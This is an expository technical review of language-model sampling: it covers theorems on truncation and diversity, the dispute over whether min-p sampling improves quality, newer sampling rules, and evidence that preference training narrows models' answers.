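Using the oracle filter for only two tokens raised the variety of meaning by about a fifth over top-k, the best ordinary rule. The difference in variety of wording was very small, and the spread within each rule is larger than the gap between the oracle and top-k. The oracle also drew evenly from the valid first tokens, so some of its advantage may come from a flatter distribution rather than from recovering badly ranked tokens. The filter is a diagnostic tool, since it needs a judge to assess every candidate token before it can draw one.

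### Small losses multiply

A cutoff that removes a few valid options at each step excludes most valid texts when the texts are long. The share of valid texts that can still be generated is the product of the shares kept at each step, and overall precision is likewise the product of the precision at each step.

Suppose 20 steps in a text are hard, meaning that any cutoff with a precision of at least 95% loses at least 20% of the valid continuations. If a user wants 90% of the texts to be valid, at most two of the hard steps can have a precision below 95%, because three would bring the share of valid texts below 0.95³, or about 86%. The other 18 steps each keep at most 80% of the valid continuations, so at most 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, of the valid texts remain reachable.

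The first theorem in *Sampling More, Getting Less* generalizes this argument. Define the precision loss of a step as the negative logarithm of its precision, and the recall loss in the same way. A step is hard if every cutoff with a precision loss of at most η has a recall loss of at least ρ. If a text has m hard steps and the overall precision is at least 1 − δ, then

recall ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1/(1 − δ))/η))

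as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The second term in those brackets limits how many hard steps can have low precision, and it doesn't grow with the length of the text. The proof assumes that the rule draws evenly from the tokens it keeps. It also takes the hard steps as given, so the evidence that real texts contain many of them has to come from measurements such as the three-token trees.

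If each of the 20 steps has ten valid tokens, there are 10²⁰ valid texts, and 1.8% of them is still about 2 × 10¹⁸. So lost coverage alone can't explain why a model keeps giving the same answer. The model must also concentrate its probability on a few of the answers it can still reach.

### Four random digits

The second theorem deals with this concentration and assumes that the order is perfect. Its assumptions are:

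- All valid answers have the same length.
- The number of valid tokens at each position doesn't depend on the earlier tokens.
- The valid tokens occupy the top ranks.
- Probability falls by a constant factor q from each rank to the next.

Raising the temperature brings q closer to 1, which flattens the distribution but keeps its form.

With ten valid digits and a requirement that each draw be valid 99% of the time, the probability of drawing beyond the tenth rank, q¹⁰, can be at most 0.01, so q can be at most about 0.63. At that limit, the first digit has a probability of 37% among the valid digits and the tenth has 0.6%. The effective number of digits is about 5.6 out of 10, a diversity of 0.56.

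For a string of digits, the diversities multiply. Four digits have a diversity of about 0.56⁴, or 10%, equivalent to choosing evenly from about 1,000 of the 10,000 possible strings. For ten digits, the diversity is 0.3%. Longer strings are also less likely to be valid than single digits, and 96% of four-digit strings are. Requiring 99% validity for the whole four-digit string lowers the effective number of choices per digit to about 4.5 and the diversity of the string to about 4%.

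In general, if validity is at least 1 − ε, then

Div ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

where m is the number of positions with at least two valid tokens. The constant c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. In the strictest case, then, each such position cuts diversity at least in half. With exactly two valid tokens per position, the model ends up using only one of them, and with ten the loss is tenfold.

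Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this by having models generate strings of two, three or four random digits. Every string is valid, so they could compute each string's exact probability by multiplying its token probabilities. They repeated the calculation at different temperatures. At the same level of validity, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was less diverse on longer strings.

The tradeoff was worse when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum. In the paper's main text, the task is to reach a target sum, but in the appendix's prompt, it is to keep the sum at or below the target. In both versions, the earlier digits limit which later digits are valid, so the theorem's assumption about the number of valid tokens doesn't hold.

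### A cutoff of exactly the right size

The researchers used a different oracle, the *size oracle*, to separate the two faults. At each step, they gave the rule the number of valid tokens but not which ones they were, and the rule kept that many from the top of the list. If the valid tokens come first, the rule keeps exactly those, and the temperature can then rise as far as necessary without reducing validity.

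When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, the size oracle scored 1.0 on both validity and diversity. This means the model ranked the valid tokens above all others, and its only error was how it distributed probability among them. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse at every combination of temperature and setting, because their cutoffs don't reliably fall where the valid tokens end. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed share of the probability, and min-p keeps tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

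When the sum of the digits was unconstrained, the size oracle often came close to the ideal result across four model families, though less readily for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fell short when the sum was constrained. The order fault therefore depends on the task. It was absent when the model chose from a familiar list, but serious when a digit's validity depended on the digits before it.

### Models without a steep slope

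The second theorem's result depends heavily on the factor q being constant. The same factor separates the first digit's probability from the second's and the tenth digit's from the first invalid token's, so any change that makes the digits more equally likely also makes invalid tokens more likely. A model that gave the ten digits nearly equal probabilities and invalid tokens much lower ones would not face this tradeoff.

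Some models come close to that. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured 18 lines of openly published models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a random integer from 1 to N, with N between 5 and 100. Ansari computed the probability of every integer directly, including the probability that the model stops after writing it, without which an answer of 17 would also count as an answer of 1. The results keep the probability of giving a valid integer at all separate from how evenly the model chooses among the valid ones. Converted into effective numbers of answers for the range from 1 to 30, they look like this for five of the models:

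| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.2 | 1.1 |

The OLMo 2 base model, trained only to predict text, gave a valid integer 99.5% of the time and chose almost evenly, with an unadjusted diversity of 0.97. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't have to produce the shape fault, at least on this task. The Gemma 3 4B base model was less reliable, giving a valid integer only 78% of the time.

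In all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare, answers were less evenly distributed after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models favored different numbers. Gemma 3 4B almost always answered 17, while Qwen3 1.7B answered 15 with a probability of 99.3% and rarely answered 17, its most likely answer before tuning. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of tuning, because the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models did not.

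Truncation contributed little to this. At T = 1, adding a top-p of 0.95 moved the distribution further from an even one by a median of only 0.035, on a scale from 0 to nearly 1. But cutoffs can make the results depend on the computer. With Qwen3 0.6B at T = 0.7, the same top-p setting left 5 of the 30 integers on one machine and 11 on another. The two machines rounded numbers differently, and this changed which tokens fell inside the cutoff.

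### What the theorems do not rule out

Both theorems apply when the model's distribution is given and the user can reshape it only by temperature or by a cutoff in the ranking. A method that violates either condition can do better.

Finlayson and colleagues proposed basis-aware sampling, which leaves the distribution alone and chooses which tokens to keep without cutting by rank. A language model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot produce every possible distribution, and some of its errors follow a pattern. The method works out which true distributions could have led a well-trained model to its actual output. If none of them gives a token zero probability, that token must be possible in the language, and the method keeps it. It can therefore drop one token and keep a less probable one. In pilot tests it beat threshold rules, but only on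 text generated close to greedily.

Changing the prompt changes the model's output distribution. *SimpleStrat* (2024) describes a method that divides the possible answers into groups before sampling. On questions with known sets of answers, such as naming one of the Great Lakes, the method increased diversity at every temperature tested.

Fine-tuning can also make the distribution more even. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) reports that after fine-tuning on random integers from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100, Llama 2 also chose almost evenly from ranges it wasn't trained on, such as 1 to 45.

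In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution, including uneven ones. In one version, they set the training target for each possible next token to the share of the desired probability that belongs to numbers continuing with that token. When every answer is equally likely, this is exactly shape calibration.

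They then tested the models on 12 kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. They measured error as how far the model's numbers would have to move to match the desired distribution, divided by the width of that distribution's middle 90%. For Qwen3-14B, the training reduced the error from 0.246 to 0.097 and raised validity from 95.5% to 99.8%. Raising the original model's temperature to 3 reduced the error only to 0.209, and at that temperature none of the 12 models gave valid answers more than 30% of the time.

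The training also affected requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city or animal, where the share of distinct answers from Gemma 3 27B rose from 5.8% to 40.1%. Side effects varied greatly between models. On 100 arithmetic word problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 62% to 2%, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 86% to 90%. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made some models reason less.

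For numbers, the simplest solution is to get the randomness from another source. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can produce fairly good random numbers if they use a tool or work through a generator's algorithm step by step, although this takes much more computation. If a model writes its own program for this, it must not fix the seed (the program's starting value), or the program will return the same number on every run.

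Ansari suggests using an external generator for closed models and, for open ones, restricting the model to valid answers and rescaling their probabilities. This makes every answer valid but doesn't change the proportions among them, so Gemma 3 4B would still answer 17 more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who can list the valid answers can instead draw one uniformly at random. Nobody can list all the valid stories or proofs, but an outside check can reject bad ones after the model writes them. Neither theorem limits what such a check can achieve.

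## The dispute over min-p sampling

Min-p is a truncation rule whose cutoff depends on how confident the model is at each step. Like every rule that cuts by rank, it cannot keep a good token while dropping a more probable bad one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported in *Turning Up the Heat* that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The machine learning conference ICLR chose their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. That June, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined the same evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that min-p does not improve quality or diversity.

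### How the cutoff moves

Min-p sampling has one setting, a fraction between 0 and 1. At each step, it multiplies the top token's probability by this fraction and discards every token whose probability is below the result. Suppose the fraction is 0.1. If the top token has a probability of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.08, and at most two other tokens can reach it. If the top token has a probability of only 0.05, the cutoff is 0.005, and up to 190 other tokens can reach it.

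This should make high temperatures safer. In the earlier example, one good token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 bad ones share the remaining 0.01. At T = 2, the bad tokens together have 91% of the probability. Top-p with p = 0.9 then keeps about 8,900 of them, whereas min-p with a fraction of 0.1 drops them all, because each is only a thousandth as probable as the top token. Nguyen and colleagues give a real example, in which a model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which falls to 34.4% at T = 3. Top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", but min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

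Raising the temperature does loosen the min-p cutoff. If b is the fraction, a token survives when

(pᵢ / p_top)^(1/T) ≥ b, which is the same as pᵢ / p_top ≥ b^T

where the probabilities are those before the temperature is applied. With b = 0.1, a token needs at least 10% of the top token's original probability at T = 1, but only 1% at T = 2 and 0.1% at T = 3. This assumes that the software applies the temperature first, which is the usual order. If it truncates first, the temperature has no effect on which tokens survive.

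### The original evidence

Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, with p = 0.9 for top-p and a fraction of 0.05 or 0.1 for min-p.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
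|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09 | 35.18 | 29.02 | 29.18 |
| 1 | 27.67 | 30.86 | 25.00 | 25.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 18.42 | 24.78 | 28.13 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 6.21 | 6.47 | 26.34 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 24.55 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy as the temperature rises, but it still loses a lot on GSM8K, where greedy decoding gets 39.35%. The GPQA results are less impressive than they look, because each question has four options and guessing would get 25%. At T = 3, the model with min-p still writes readable answers, but they are no more accurate than guesses. On the much larger Mistral Large, min-p also scored much higher at high temperatures, but its best GPQA score was 38.17%, below the 40.18% that top-p reached at T = 0.5, the best in that comparison.

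GPT-4 Turbo judged creative writing from each rule against writing from plain sampling at T = 1. The best min-p setting, a fraction of 0.1 at T = 1.5, won 56.5% of the time (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points). The same setting with a different random seed won 52.9% of the time.

Finally, 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B. They saw three short stories for each combination of rule, temperature (1, 2 or 3) and diversity setting, and scored each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The "high diversity" settings were 0.9 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p, and the "low diversity" settings were 0.1 for top-p and 0.2 for min-p. In the version that ICLR reviewed, the researchers wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

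### Re-analyzing the ratings

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published data also contained ratings for sampling without truncation. These made up a third of all scores, but the reviewed paper didn't mention them. Nguyen and colleagues added them to the results table after the critics raised the issue.

The claim that min-p was consistently better depended on a single statistical test that pooled all the settings, including one that was very unfavorable to top-p. With p = 0.1, top-p keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so it is close to greedy decoding. The three stories generated at this setting scored about 2 out of 10 for diversity, which lowered top-p's average.

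The critics therefore tested the high-diversity settings one by one, making 12 comparisons across two scores, three temperatures and two rival rules. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level, but running more tests makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.4%. At that threshold, min-p was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at T = 3.

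Failing such a test does not prove that two rules are equal, and min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. But each average depends on only three stories. Plain sampling at T = 1 has no diversity setting, yet participants rated it in both the low-diversity and high-diversity parts of the survey, and its quality scores were 7.55 and 7.96. That difference of 0.41 is larger than min-p's 0.35 lead over top-p in the high-diversity part at T = 1. The test treats the three stories as fixed, so it can't show whether another three would have scored the same.

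The critics also disputed two claims that don't depend on the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had written that participants often described min-p's stories as more coherent and creative, but Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the written comments and found that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p. The reviewed paper claimed that over 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and several reviewers cited this number in the paper's favor. It came from a search that returned many false positives, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew it. Several major libraries do offer min-p, but that is weak evidence that it works better.

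### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues replied in a revised version of the paper, mainly with a new human study. They explained that the software in the first study had truncated before applying the temperature, which weakens the effect of truncation at high temperatures. They also thought participants had overlooked incoherent text, since a passage containing "water cascader down massive cavern" had received 7 or 8 out of 10. The new study applied the temperature first, used one full-length story per setting, and told participants to penalize incoherence. Each cell in the table gives quality, then diversity.

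| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

Min-p has a clear advantage at high temperatures. At T = 3, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 still gives a passable story, while every other setting gives nonsense. But users can choose a lower temperature. The best top-p result (7.37 and 6.97, at T = 2) and plain sampling at T = 1 are both within the margin of error of the best min-p results.

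The table gives min-p at T = 2 a diversity score of 7.80, the highest in the study, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published ratings that it should be 5.80. That correction could change this assessment, because it would make min-p worse on both scores at T = 2 than at T = 1. Either way, participants saw only one story per setting, so their diversity scores can't measure how much separate outputs differ.

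The order of operations also can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. It doesn't affect plain sampling, which truncates nothing, yet plain sampling's quality score at T = 3 fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. A hidden cutoff in the first study would explain the drop, since the library it used, Hugging Face Transformers, kept only the 50 most probable tokens by default. The stricter instructions may also have contributed.

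### Equal tuning

According to a blog post by Schaeffer (2025), the re-analysis began after a Stanford PhD student spent three months trying to improve on min-p. He came to believe that he could make any sampling method win by choosing which results to present.

Trying more settings for one rule can make it look better without any dishonesty, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose every setting of two rules scores 40% on average, with a standard deviation of one point. Someone who tries one setting of the first rule and ten of the second can expect a best score of 40% for the first and about 41.5% for the second. In the judge-model tests, Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling.

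Schaeffer and colleagues compared the sampling rules on GSM8K with equal amounts of tuning. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Top-k, top-p and min-p each had six settings per temperature, while plain sampling had only the temperature to vary. For each number of settings from 1 to 100, they drew that many at random for each rule, recorded the rule's best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. For 15 of the 18 model versions, the rule made little difference, and for the other three, top-p did better. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format was wrong for most of the models. With the standard format, min-p did better on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, and the other results hardly changed.

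The sweep refutes the claim that min-p makes models more accurate in general. It is weaker evidence about the tradeoff between accuracy and diversity, because it measured only accuracy. Many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where truncation removes little, and at T = 0 all four rules give the same output. The rules were therefore likely to reach similar peak accuracy, even if one had been much better at combining accuracy with diversity.

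### Best settings and bad settings

One sampler beats another only if it does better when each is at its best setting. The best setting is the one with the highest quality at a given level of diversity, so a fair comparison needs the whole quality-diversity frontier. Doing better at a temperature of T = 3 shows that a method tolerates a bad setting, which is useful but doesn't show that it is better at its best setting. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.08% with top-p at T = 3 and 61.03% with min-p at a fraction of 0.2. At T = 0.7, it scored 93.48% with top-p and 92.42% with min-p.

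Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature and don't change it. Min-p is the safer choice for a user who wants a high temperature and won't tune anything else. They also cite independent tests that confirm its advantage at medium and high temperatures, and a reinforcement learning project that used it at T = 1.5 to generate varied training data.

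*Turning Up the Heat*, which introduced min-p, also compares frontiers, and the critics' sweep doesn't address that comparison. It tests 20 settings each of min-p and top-p on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, measuring the accuracy of a majority vote over several solutions and the diversity of the correct ones, and min-p came out ahead. *Control the Temperature* also favors min-p over top-p on combined quality and diversity, but finds it level with top-k on two of three math tasks and slightly ahead on the third. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared samplers at a validity of at least 0.8, top-k gave more varied stories than min-p. These results suggest that min-p may have a better frontier than top-p on some tasks, but not that it is better than the older rules in general.

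The difference matters when other researchers build on the result. "Artificial Hivemind", a prize-winning 2025 paper on how alike models' answers are, tested min-p as a way to increase diversity. It found that 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 and concluded that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, objects that a rule never shown to increase diversity can't support this conclusion. The objection is sound, since min-p only removes tokens and can therefore add variety only by making a higher temperature usable. The conclusion may still be right for other reasons.

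### Randomness only where it is safe

Min-p uses only the probabilities to set how many tokens to keep, and these can be ambiguous. Two equally probable tokens may both be good ways to continue, or they may be two numbers of which only one is right. *Control the Temperature* describes *selective sampling*, which is meant to distinguish these cases. It samples at a high temperature where a different token would do no harm and takes the top token everywhere else.

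In one of the paper's examples, a model is adding up the cost of sports gear and has written "So the cleats cost". Its top choice for the next token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115. If it samples 30 instead, it ends up with 105. The researchers define the *sampling risk* of a partial text x as

risk(x) = R(x) − Σᵥ p(v) × R(x, v)

R(x) is 1 if continuing greedily from x gives the right final answer, and 0 otherwise. R(x, v) is defined the same way, but with token v added to x first. The sum is the chance of getting the right answer after drawing one token at random and then continuing greedily. If greedy decoding from x succeeds but tokens with a total probability of 0.3 lead to wrong answers, the risk is 0.3.

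A few such steps can cause most of the errors. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and sampling has a 10% chance of causing an error at each of ten tokens and no chance at the other 190. If any error ruins the solution, sampling at every step gives a correct answer only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. Taking the top token at those ten steps avoids these errors and leaves the other 190 free to vary.

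Measuring the risk requires the correct answer, which a user doesn't have, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict risky positions from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. To create the training data, they took math problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved by greedy decoding. At each position up to the 300th token, they inserted each of several top tokens in turn, completed the solution greedily, and checked the result. About 500 training problems were enough. When the classifier flags a position, the model takes its top token, and otherwise it samples with min-p at a fraction of 0.1.

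To test the method, the researchers generated 25 solutions per problem at a range of temperatures. They measured quality as the share of correct answers, and diversity as the share of distinct n-grams among the correct solutions. The table gives the area under the quality-diversity curve; a larger area is better.

| Task | Selective sampling | Min-p | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
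| GSM-Symbolic | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Minerva prealgebra | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

This is much fairer than a comparison at one high temperature, because it covers the whole curve and the researchers tested several settings of the older rules before choosing min-p at 0.1 as the main baseline. The gain was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. The classifier chose the top token at 2% of positions on GSM8K at T = 1, and at 44% on the harder Minerva problems at T = 3.

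Selective sampling does better partly because its classifier was trained on problems with known answers, while min-p uses only the current probabilities. Switching to greedy decoding whenever the entropy crossed a threshold did not work as well, so the model's uncertainty alone does not predict well where errors happen. A classifier trained on Minerva also beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic, but each new model needs its own classifier, and all three tasks are mathematical. The added variety is in how the solutions are worded, since every correct solution to a problem ends with the same answer. Extending the method to fiction would require some other measure of success, because a story has no correct answer from which to compute the risk.

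### Top-H, p-less and min-k

Other successors to min-p still use only the probabilities. Min-p's cutoff depends only on the top token's probability, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is concentrated in a few tokens or spread over thousands. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the entropy of the whole distribution. Top-H adds tokens in order, starting with the most likely, and stops before the entropy of their rescaled probabilities exceeds 0.4 times that of the full distribution. If 100 tokens are equally likely, min-p keeps all of them and top-H keeps six.

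Such a strict rule holds up well at high temperatures, but so does a stricter min-p. In the tests with Llama 3.1 70B at T = 3, raising min-p's fraction from 0.05 to 0.2 improved accuracy from 6.07% to 61.03%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried values of their own setting from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05, but kept min-p at 0.1 and top-p at 0.9. They emphasize a gain of 25.63 points over min-p, on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B at T = 2. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes this gain to creative writing.

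The gap was even larger at T = 1, where top-H scored 76.35% and min-p 48.90% with the same model. But Nguyen and colleagues had measured 82.18% for min-p with that model, temperature and fraction, which suggests that something in the newer test lowered min-p's score. With the two other models at T = 1, top-H led min-p by 3.6 and 1.3 points. The main GSM8K comparison includes no temperature below 1, so it doesn't show which rule is better when each is used at its best setting.

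P-less sampling, presented as an ICLR oral in 2026, has no setting to tune except the temperature. Its cutoff is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Schaeffer argues that its evaluation repeats the problems of the min-p paper. The main results compare p-less with other rules at their default settings, using a score that averages accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2. In a broader search, reported for one of three models, top-p with p = 0.4 scored 0.264 on GSM8K and p-less scored 0.267. The human study compared p-less at T = 2 with default sampling at T = 1, so it can't separate the effects of the rule and the temperature. Schaeffer also reports that the differences largely vanish in preliminary tests with equal tuning, but agrees that a rule that needs no tuning and tolerates high temperatures is useful.

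In *Min-K Sampling* (2026), Ding, Li and colleagues criticize top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. Min-k sets its cutoff from the local shape of the logits, which is meant to keep the same tokens at any temperature. An earlier rule, top-nσ, already does this by keeping every token whose logit is within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Dividing all logits by the temperature scales the gaps between them and their standard deviation equally, so the same tokens survive. Min-p also keeps the same tokens if the software truncates before applying the temperature. To show that min-k improves the tradeoff, a test would have to compare it with min-p applied before temperature, with both methods tuned equally and at the same level of diversity.

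## How training on human preferences narrows a model's answers

Min-p and competing sampling methods adjust the probabilities a model produces, and a chat model has usually put most of its probability on a few answers before sampling begins. The base models in Ansari's study chose almost evenly among integers but their instruction-tuned versions did not, so much of the variety was lost during training.

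Developers turn a base model into an assistant through several steps of *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the language model learns to make the preferred ones more probable. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) does this by training a *reward model* to predict the results of these comparisons, then training the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

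In 2023, Kirk and colleagues measured how RLHF affects the variety of a model's answers. RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety for general instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Later studies cover many more models and kinds of request.

### Ten requests, three answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 chat models each prompt ten times at T = 1 and counted the distinct answers. Two answers are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names doesn't count. The classifier used to identify distinct answers agreed with people on 79% of test pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so the counts are approximate.

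Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. Asked the same question, eight of the researchers each named a different car. They all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied even more.

Larger models in the same family often gave fewer distinct answers. The table also shows *utility*, a score out of 10 that gives credit only for answers that differ from the earlier ones. Each answer is weighted by its quality and by the chance that the user is still asking for more, assuming that 80% of users continue after each answer.

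| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers but had the lowest utility, so a large part of its variety was of little use. Among the Gemma models, the smallest scored highest on both measures.

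### The same answer from different models

A user could try to get around this by asking several models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether that helps in *Artificial Hivemind*, collecting 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

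For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in the original study's min-p test. The repetition is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared, and Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

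*Artificial Hivemind* describes two clusters of answers, "river" and "weaver", to its best-known prompt, a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the study's answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, which is even more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. People might also choose a river very often, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time, but neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

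### Elias in the lighthouse

Models repeat some details that are too rare in human writing for imitation to explain the repetition. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five slightly different prompts to ask for a story, and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each of four models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

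"Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in these stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary published novels. To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3. The 11 words were also rare in its pretraining data, but they were more common in the stories used for post-training, especially in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the 11 words |
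|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

This links the words to preference data, but it doesn't explain why they dominate. Even in the DPO data, 92% of the stories contain none of them, and the fine-tuning data contain more such stories in total. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the model learns to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice. They haven't tested this, and they counted only the accepted answer in each DPO pair. Since DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, a stronger test would check whether the 11 words are rarer in the rejected ones.

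### How a taste for the familiar acts like a low temperature

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a general mechanism they call *typicality bias*. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If judges give such text slightly higher scores than it deserves, preference training will favor the most familiar of several equally good answers.

The argument needs only a little algebra. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer y, and let u(y) be the answer's true quality. The judges' reward is

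r(y) = u(y) + a × log p(y)

where a is the strength of the bias. RLHF looks for a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without moving too far from p. It maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y) − b × KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is zero when q and p are the same and grows as they separate, and b is the strength of the penalty. Collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

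−b × Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / (p(y) × exp(r(y)/b)) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −b times the KL divergence between q and the distribution proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/b). It is therefore largest when q equals that distribution. Substituting the reward gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(u(y)/b)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to p^(1 + a/b). Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so the bias has the same effect as applying a temperature of b/(a + b) to whole answers.

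For example, suppose the base model splits its probability 60/40 between two equally good jokes, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The exponent is 6, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.17. The ratio between the jokes rises from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, so the split becomes 92/8. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40.

A small difference in true quality can have the same effect. If a = 0 but the first joke is better by 0.2, its advantage grows by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and the split is again 92/8. A narrow set of answers therefore doesn't prove that the judges were biased toward the familiar.

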